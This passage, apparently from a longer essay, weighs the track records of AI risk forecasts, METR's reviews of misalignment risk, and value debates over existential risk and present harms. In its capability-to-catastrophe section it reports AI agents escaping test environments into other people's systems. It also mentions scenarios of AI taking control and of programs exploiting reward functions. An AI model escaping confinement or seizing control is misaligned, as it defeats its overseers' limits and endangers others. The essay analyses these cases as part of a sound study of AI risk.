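Garfinkel also discusses a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team with a few deep insights would write a program that could run on modest hardware. The program would then rewrite itself and rapidly become more capable. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky said it was at least plausible that economic output could rise by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky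 was underrating the importance of computing power and "content", meaning data.

Yudkowsky based this forecast partly on the size of the human genome, which fits in less than a gigabyte, and on the small difference in brain design that seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. But a genome doesn't contain what a person learns in twenty years, and AI companies have since found that supplying the equivalent takes enormous amounts of data and computing. A sudden takeoff could still happen, so the forecast hasn't strictly failed, but the part about modest hardware looks very bad. Hanson's side of the argument looks better, although he didn't foresee modern neural networks either. Some readers of the review would have judged Hanson more harshly.

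Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked". In later reflections on the review, he conceded that he should have explained how he chose them and that he hadn't shown how to weigh them against Yudkowsky's long experience of the subject. He also said he might drop one of the six, which concerned a technical argument about rational agents. He still saw a "bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions". He rejected the excuse that the nanotechnology forecast was a youthful essay, arguing that few people that age decide a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and found an organization to prevent it.

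The main reply to Garfinkel was that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed track record. Cautious researchers have cleaner records because they say less, and many of them have since moved towards Yudkowsky's views. On this view, people should look to him for ideas worth taking seriously rather than exact probabilities. Garfinkel answered that originality and reliability are different things, and that people already take AI risk seriously, so it now matters whether the chance of disaster is 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

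Garfinkel and the critic disagreed less than it seemed. The critic accepted a good case that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, and Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky is unusually original. A reader can therefore take Yudkowsky's arguments seriously while giving his near-certainty very little weight.

### Whether language models disproved a claim about human values

For years Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that human values are too complicated for programmers to write down as a formula, and that an AI optimizing a formula with something missing might produce a worthless or horrible future. GPT-4 later followed instructions fairly sensibly and gave ordinary answers to everyday moral questions.

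In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should change their minds about part of the alignment problem. His reason was that people now have a system that can estimate for them how good or bad an outcome is, though it isn't superintelligent and can't kill them. If MIRI thought that getting such a system safely was one of the hard parts, that part was easier than it thought. People often misread Barnett as saying that MIRI had expected AI not to understand human values. He explicitly says this isn't his claim, and in MIRI's stories about superintelligence, the AI usually understands those values perfectly well.

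An AI can know what people value without caring about it, but Barnett had already allowed for that. A better answer to him is that an approximation of human values may work in conversation and fail when a much stronger system searches for whatever scores highest on it. Yudkowsky once wrote that if someone began altering an exact thousand-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI produced would fall rapidly. Nobody has tested this with a very powerful optimizer, but the worry is reasonable because programs do find exploits in their reward functions.

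Others in the discussion agreed with Barnett that opinion had changed. One wrote that around 2007, people in the field thought that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a usable form, and that it would kill everyone first. By 2023 they had learned that a language model could do it.

The dispute has lasted because the original claim, "human values are hard to specify," is not specific enough. It could mean that nobody can write those values out by hand, which still seems right; that no safe system could supply a usable approximation of them, which now looks wrong; or that nobody can make a powerful system act on them reliably, which remains open. Barnett has found a real failure on the second reading, but the AI risk argument depends mostly on the third.

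### Kokotajlo's story of 2026

Kokotajlo wrote his story, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He describes writing the most realistic history of 2022 he could, assuming it had happened, writing 2023 on that basis, and continuing. In 2026 he went through the results with Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk, who published the conversation as *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

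| What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| In 2023, AI revenue would cover training costs of over $100 million. | It did. OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023. |
| The United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024. | It did so in late 2022. |
| By 2025, making models bigger would matter less than letting them run longer and work together in "bureaucracies". | Companies built models that reason at length, and agents that check one another's work. |
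| The chip shortage would ease in 2024 as new factories opened. | The shortage got worse and nearly all the factories were late. |
| Companies would make agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. | They used coding, mathematics and web research instead. |
| AI propaganda would help split the internet into separate partisan worlds. | It hasn't, as far as anyone can tell. |
| Hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly in 2026. | They do, and Kokotajlo puts the number in the billions. |

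Scott Alexander, who later worked with Kokotajlo on a second scenario, AI 2027, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that "He got it all right", before admitting that this wasn't literally true. Even if each of twenty independent claims in a story has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the author should expect sixteen successes, and the chance of twenty is about 1 per cent. Counting the claims separately is fairer, and by that standard Kokotajlo did very well. His most impressive claims concern the order of events, from systems that predict text to chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and then agents. Collier says that not many people were forecasting such revenues in 2021.

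Selection is still a problem, since people talk about this story because its predictions turned out well. If a hundred researchers had written one, the best would look impressive even if luck explained most of its success. Kokotajlo says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. AI 2027 is a better test because he had already attracted attention when he helped write it. It describes a rapid takeoff that ends with AI agents able to take control from humanity. Kokotajlo's own organization estimates that events have so far moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, where the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

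### Almost everyone expected too little

The writer Benjamin Todd compared eighteen months of AI forecasts with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had an interest in finding that progress was fast. But he also scored his own forecasts, and two of the five formal ones were much too low.

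| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI can do with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
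| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic than most about both benchmarks but still underestimated progress. He says he assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly slow down again, and that he misread low scores. On a curve of steady progress, going from 2 to 4 per cent can be as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so models may score very low on a benchmark shortly before they master it.

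AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

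According to Todd, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were the only group mostly too optimistic. Developments the company heads expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. However, the five measures in the table aren't independent, because better models raise both benchmark scores and revenue. A forecaster who misjudged one trend would therefore get several measures wrong.

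Earlier scores from the Forecasting Research Institute support the same conclusion. The institute checked the questions from its 2022 tournament that had since closed. Four concerned AI's results on three benchmarks and whether it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relationship with how likely they thought human extinction was.

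The specialists, who were more worried about AI, also predicted more accurately how fast it would improve. That is a reason to distrust superforecasters' instinct that little will change, but it doesn't show that the specialists' fear was correct. The lack of a relationship between accuracy and fear also makes it hard to settle the argument by comparing track records.

### The critics' predictions

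Gebru and Torres's main claims are about the past and present, so there are few predictions to check. They did say that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that claim gets some support from the fact that evaluators now struggle to rule out misalignment.

Critics of AI's abilities have made riskier predictions. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make this kind of progress in mathematics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Marcus was proved wrong within about fifteen months, and his prediction counts as a clear failure under the rules used to hold Yudkowsky to 2010.

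Other sceptical claims are harder to score. In Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell discuss tasks that showed how little common sense chatbots had, such as working out why a chatbot kept losing at rock-paper-scissors when it always went first. These were observations about the systems of the day, so it would be unfair to count them as failed predictions when a later model does better. They also can't count as successful predictions about what AI would never do.

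People who expected the economy to change slowly have been right so far. AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the pace of change depends on institutions. But Todd expected this too, and Kokotajlo wrote in his story that AI wouldn't raise GDP growth by 2026, so the result doesn't distinguish the two camps. The wave of propaganda that some people feared hasn't appeared, but that doesn't distinguish them either. Collier points out that many people who were fairly sceptical about AI in 2021 feared misinformation as much as Kokotajlo did.

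The two sides have mostly erred in opposite directions. Yudkowsky and his circle expected far too much of AI in the 2000s, and nearly everyone else expected too little in the 2020s. Their combined record gives no reason to think that either side's way of thinking is generally reliable.

### Admitting mistakes

Race scientists often responded to a failed test by replacing the measure and keeping the conclusion, as Lee and Pearson did when they gave up skull size and turned to the folds of the brain. Someone who changes their reasons is doing something different if they also become less confident or accept a new test that could go against them.

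Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. On Garfinkel's reading, though, the mistake he regrets is taking so long to see that AI was dangerous, and he hasn't publicly drawn any lesson from his failed forecasts. In 1999 he expected nanotechnology to kill everyone soon unless something stopped it. By the early 2010s he gave AI about a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and by 2022 he put the chance close to 100 per cent. He kept expecting imminent doom from a different technology, which is uncomfortably like race scientists keeping their racial hierarchy when they changed what they measured. In his favour, he also gave up his plan to build superintelligence as quickly as possible, at some sacrifice, since his institute existed to carry it out.

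Other researchers revised their arguments more. The early arguments rested on a sudden takeoff, a premise many people in the field have since stopped relying on. Carlsmith's version does without it. A critic can still find it suspicious that researchers kept the conclusion after dropping the premise it used to rest on. But Carlsmith gives the conclusion a much lower probability than Yudkowsky does, as one would expect from an honest revision.

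Kokotajlo went through his own story line by line and told Collier that he was "probably just wrong" about propaganda. He also said that the effect might be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. That may be true, since people who run bot farms don't publish their results, but a forecast is weak if no one can tell whether it came true.

Sceptics do something similar. A note in the Princeton CITP discussion says that a new kind of image generator no longer has one of the faults the speakers describe, but that their broader point about machines lacking context still stands. That may be true, but to show that it isn't a patch, sceptics would have to name a task that a machine without context could never do.

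### From capability to catastrophe

Another prediction of the AI risk argument is that capable systems will do things their makers tried to prevent. In 2026 several organizations disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other people's computer systems, and *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) described patterns across the industry. These incidents partly support the prediction, because the agents pursued tasks past boundaries that people thought were secure. But people had set the tasks, and in the four cases in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that "rogue" makes software sound like a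 person and hides more important issues. He is right that the word suggests too much, since the incidents don't show an agent with plans of its own for the future.

The evaluator METR (2026) found that agents inside AI companies could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress is easy to check. Yet METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave as its best guess that Anthropic was right to claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, and they put less weight on safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods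 would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing.

METR drew on much more private data for a second assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's own rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

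By METR's assessment, then, anyone who expected models this capable to be catastrophically dangerous already was wrong. Most of the well-known warnings concern more capable systems and remain untested. A sceptic can fairly object that the same defence is available each time a new model turns out to be harmless. Defenders could respond by stating in advance which capabilities would lead them to expect danger, and what they would conclude if a model had those capabilities and no harm followed.

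Correct predictions about AI capabilities support the fear of catastrophe only indirectly. Suppose someone in 2021 considered three possible futures, giving rapid progress by 2026 a 20 per cent chance in the first and an 80 per cent chance in each of the other two.

| Future | Probability in 2021 | After seeing rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops slowly | 40% | 14% |
| AI develops fast and people keep control | 40% | 57% |
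| AI develops fast and causes a catastrophe | 20% | 29% |

The chance of catastrophe rises from 20 to 29 per cent because the benchmark scores make slow progress look less likely. If progress is fast, control is still twice as likely as catastrophe, because the same scores were expected in both cases.

A forecaster's success might also indicate good general judgment. Collier asked Kokotajlo how far his record should move her towards believing AI 2027, and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said the earlier story covered a few steps from text prediction to agents, while AI 2027 requires more steps, including entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion. His record is evidence of his ability to predict what engineers would try next with technology they already had. The later steps depend on what AI systems would want and whether people could stop them, and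 none of his successful predictions tested his judgment about that.

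## Whether the core claims contain contested values

A forecast about AI turns out right or wrong whatever anyone cares about. Calling an outcome a catastrophe is a different kind of claim, and so is saying that preventing it should come before other work. People who argue about AI risk often run three things together:

- the factual claim that AI may kill nearly everyone or permanently take control from people;
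- a valuation of what would be lost;
- the priority that preventing it should have over other problems.

Someone can accept the factual claim that AI could cause human extinction without agreeing that reducing the risk should be a priority. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent might still want governments to spend the money on malaria instead, because nobody knows how to lower that risk.

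### The valuation inside "existential risk"

What Torres calls the canonical sense of "existential risk" comes from Bostrom, who defines it as a threat of "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or of "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Whether a threat meets the second condition depends on what counts as desirable. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that longtermists usually mean reaching technological maturity, the stage at which people have nearly all the control over nature they could ever have. A permanent failure to reach that stage would therefore count as an existential catastrophe.

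The post calls such failures "stagnation risks" and argues that they should be treated separately. Most ethical views support preventing extinction, but how much people mind stagnation, or the "dysgenic pressures" on Bostrom's 2002 list, depends on what they think the future is for.

For AI, the contested half of the definition makes little difference to the estimate. Only Carlsmith's sixth premise, that a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, is mainly about values. Without it, his original figures give a 5.4 per cent chance that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power. Including it lowers the result to 5.1 per cent, so a reader who dislikes the term "existential catastrophe" can drop it and barely change the estimate. But losing power isn't the same as dying, and someone who expected machines to rule kindly might not consider it a catastrophe.

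### Astronomical stakes

The usual longtermist case for prioritizing extinction risk relies on figures like Bostrom's estimate that 10⁵⁸ digital people could exist in the future. On that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁸ would be worth ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive.

The arithmetic depends on several premises that many people reject. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, list the main ones: the future population will probably be enormous, its members' lives will be good on the whole, and a future with more good lives in it is better, other things being equal. Plenty of people care about making lives better but see no loss in a happy person never existing, because nobody would be there to suffer the loss. The calculation also gives full weight to tiny probabilities, as in Pascal's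 mugging.

Shulman and Thornley are advising longtermists, but they think the argument "overshoots". A government that took it seriously would build self-sufficient colonies, perhaps deep underground, and permanently cut their residents off from the world so that they could rebuild civilization after a disaster. It would pay researchers large salaries not to work on slightly risky technologies, and cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund all this. Voters would remove that government from office, so a democracy can't base its policy on the moral premise, even if the premise is true.

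### Counting only people alive today

A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Even the sceptics' final estimate in the 2023 forecasting project, 0.12 per cent, amounts to 9.6 million.

How much it is worth spending to prevent this depends on how much danger the money would remove. Shulman and Thornley work this out for the United States by the method its government uses for road safety:

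1. They assume that a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion. They also assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
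3. The Department of Transportation values a statistical life at between $7 million and $16.5 million, based on what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. At $7 million, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting it at 7 per cent a year leaves $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans alive in 2025, so the programme passes even if future generations count for nothing.

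The weak part of the argument is the claimed reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Most of the money would go on pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI. By their method, $10 billion spent on AI alone would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If the sceptics' 0.12 per cent risk is spread evenly up to 2100, the risk in one decade is about 1 in 6,400, so the money would have to remove roughly a tenth of it, which is far from absurd. But anyone who puts the risk at one in a million should reject the spending, because removing that risk entirely would be worth only about $650 million.

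Cost-benefit analysis has its own contested values. This version counts only Americans, and it measures the value of safety by what people will pay for it, which depends on how rich they are. Still, governments were already using the method to regulate traffic and pollution, and it does not derive from transhumanism.

The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no value.

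However, leaving out future generations can also make the danger more acceptable. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. Under one common assumption about how much people value extra consumption, the answer is 33 per cent. If they are more averse to risk and gain little from extra consumption, such as a fourth television, it falls to 2 per cent or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even quite cautious people would accept about 25 per cent, because for them dying of cancer is as bad as being killed by AI.

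Bostrom (2026) takes this reasoning further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Considering only people who already exist, he finds that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In a simplified example, someone expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,000 with it, if it goes well. If every year counts equally, they should accept any chance of immediate death below 96 per cent. Bostrom's models are more careful, and his introduction warns that they omit important considerations, including the effect on humanity's long-term survival. The mathematician Olle Häggström still calls the position "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. Unlike a patient who consents to surgery, the other eight billion people who would bear this risk have not been asked.

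Two people who agree that the risk is 10 per cent may therefore disagree about whether to slow AI development or speed it up. A longtermist would see little loss in waiting fifty years for a safer system, but someone who cares only about people alive today would object that most of them would die before it arrived. Concern about extinction doesn't depend on longtermism, but the case for delay is weaker without it.

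### How much evidence is enough

Heather Douglas holds that the harm a mistake would do should affect how much evidence people demand. The classic source for this view is the philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 essay *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner argued that nobody ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Philosophers call the chance of deciding wrongly inductive risk.

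Suppose a false alarm costs A, a missed danger costs M, and precautions would work. They are worth taking if the probability p that the danger is real satisfies

p × M > (1 − p) × A, which is the same as p > A / (A + M)

If missing the danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, people should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent. Criminal courts treat a false alarm as the worse error. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when it is more than about 91 per cent sure.

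The philosopher Huw Price applies this to AI in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could end the species. He calls a 2023 *Nature* editorial "little short of reckless" for telling readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

Price's principle is sound, but he says little about A. Grounding every aircraft would also prevent crashes, and halting AI for no reason could delay the cures in Jones's model.

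Andreessen sets the opposite standard, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into separate premises, classes this one as evaluative, not factual. The two standards conflict less than they seem to, because a person can use Andreessen's to decide what to believe and Price's to decide what to do, as when a homeowner doubts that the house will ever burn down but still buys insurance.

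Rudner's critics use the same distinction. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks Rudner's defenders have failed to answer two of them, Richard Jeffrey and Isaac Levi. Jeffrey held that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities, not to accept or reject hypotheses. Levi held that Rudner's argument confuses decisions about action with decisions about belief. Both objections help to keep values out of the factual claim about AI. How bad extinction would be affects M, not p, and a forecaster who puts p at 5 per cent doesn't have to say whether that is enough to act on.

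A mistake can also harm some people more than others. When American politicians accepted Brigham's ranking of recruits, the error harmed would-be immigrants. If worry about extinction is a false alarm and draws attention away from discrimination, it will harm people who already face discrimination.

### Whose harms count

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that the AI safety and AI ethics camps would differ even if they agreed on the probabilities. Safety research mostly reflects a wish to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones. Ethics research gives more weight to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Many researchers fit neither description, as Bristow and colleagues stress, but more evidence about AI wouldn't remove the difference between the camps. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent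 cultural imposition* quotes a harsher criticism, that rich countries are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer ones.

In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro try to measure whose harms the safety field studies. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as if he represented all humanity. They reasoned that if safety research does the same, it should rarely mention harm to Black people. They had a language model sort 69,290 conference papers, by title and abstract, into ethics, safety, reliability and everything else, then examine the ethics and safety papers in more detail.

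| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all papers, 2020 | 0.5% | about 5% |
| Share of all papers, 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Abstract names Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 of 2,182 | 77 of 4,226 |

Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and six of those did so incidentally, as one attribute in a dataset. Silva and Oduro also found papers showing that toxic language filters and some alignment training harm speakers of African American English. Safety methods cause these harms, yet the papers present them as ethics problems. Companies make a similar distinction, in that most of their frameworks for handling severe AI risks contain no trigger for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover discrimination in some form.

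The method exaggerates the gap. Silva and Oduro's definitions put most work on social bias in language models in the ethics category, so they concede that the finding that race research counts as ethics is "partly true by construction". This problem also affects the count of eight to some extent, although they treat it as unaffected, because the definitions would usually have excluded a paper about racial bias from the safety category before anyone counted. A better measure is the wording of the 254 papers in either category that deal substantially with race. Only three of them describe the racial harm in the language of safety.

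An abstract may also leave out something that the paper discusses. Silva and Oduro's definition of safety is narrow, too. Their model classed as safety only 27 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had put in that category in their study of co-authorship. Silva and Oduro also didn't record mentions of race in ordinary technical papers, so there is no way to tell from their data whether safety researchers neglect race more than other computer scientists do.

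Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake". Their figures suggest a more ordinary explanation for part of the pattern, which is that most of the safety papers are about how models work, how to attack them and how to train them. Only 28, or 1.3 per cent, are mainly about keeping control of AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons, so a focus on extinction isn't why the field ignores race.

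The study measures what researchers choose to work on, which has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. But its figures do make it harder to believe safety researchers' claim to be protecting all of humanity, because they so seldom ask who is already being hurt.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction argument is about what to prioritise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs it from newspaper articles and blog posts. According to the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. These effects are said to distract people from the harm AI does now.

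Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and executives in the tobacco and energy industries have usually gained influence by playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. They admit there are some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend effort on cleaning the training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

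One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so critics may want to check the examples. The Californian example is out of date, because the governor signed a law on the most advanced AI systems the following year. But this doesn't show that anyone dropped a law against present harms to make room for it.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about the threat to humanity raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of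 a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which participants in every group rated as more likely than extinction.

One exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment repeated the test on a larger sample of 4,800 new participants and found no such difference. Since Hoes and Gilardi had also registered their hypotheses in advance, the earlier difference was probably due to chance.

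Message testing supports this picture, since extinction isn't a very good way to get the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that concern about AI rose more when the messages described nearby harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health.

But critics worry more about legislators and funders than about newspaper readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Showing people five headlines in a survey is also a poor test of what years of lobbying might do. Silva and Oduro's counts offer some evidence about research. While safety research was growing, the number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and ethics kept roughly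 the same share of all papers. But its share at the main technical conferences had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025. So safety hasn't replaced ethics research, but ethics might have grown faster without it. To find out, someone would have to follow particular budgets and see whether money for extinction risk was taken from work on present harms.

### When the ranking is the claim

Race scientists couldn't have set their values aside so easily. Morton claimed that some peoples were superior to others. Without that judgment, he had only a table of average skull volumes, which gave nobody a reason to do anything. To justify slavery with his measurements, its defenders needed a ranking of human worth, which the people ranked lowest had no reason to accept.

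The claim that AI may kill everyone doesn't rank people. To be concerned about it, a person only has to think it would be bad if everyone died, and Gebru can agree with Yudkowsky about that while rejecting nearly everything else he hopes for.

Arguments about AI risk resemble race science more closely when their advocates want more than human survival. Someone who says that humanity must become posthuman, or that a future without technological maturity would be a catastrophe, is ranking ways of life by qualities they happen to admire. Intelligence, itself a word of praise, is usually one of the main qualities. Someone content with an ordinary human future can accept every forecast about AI and still reject that ranking.
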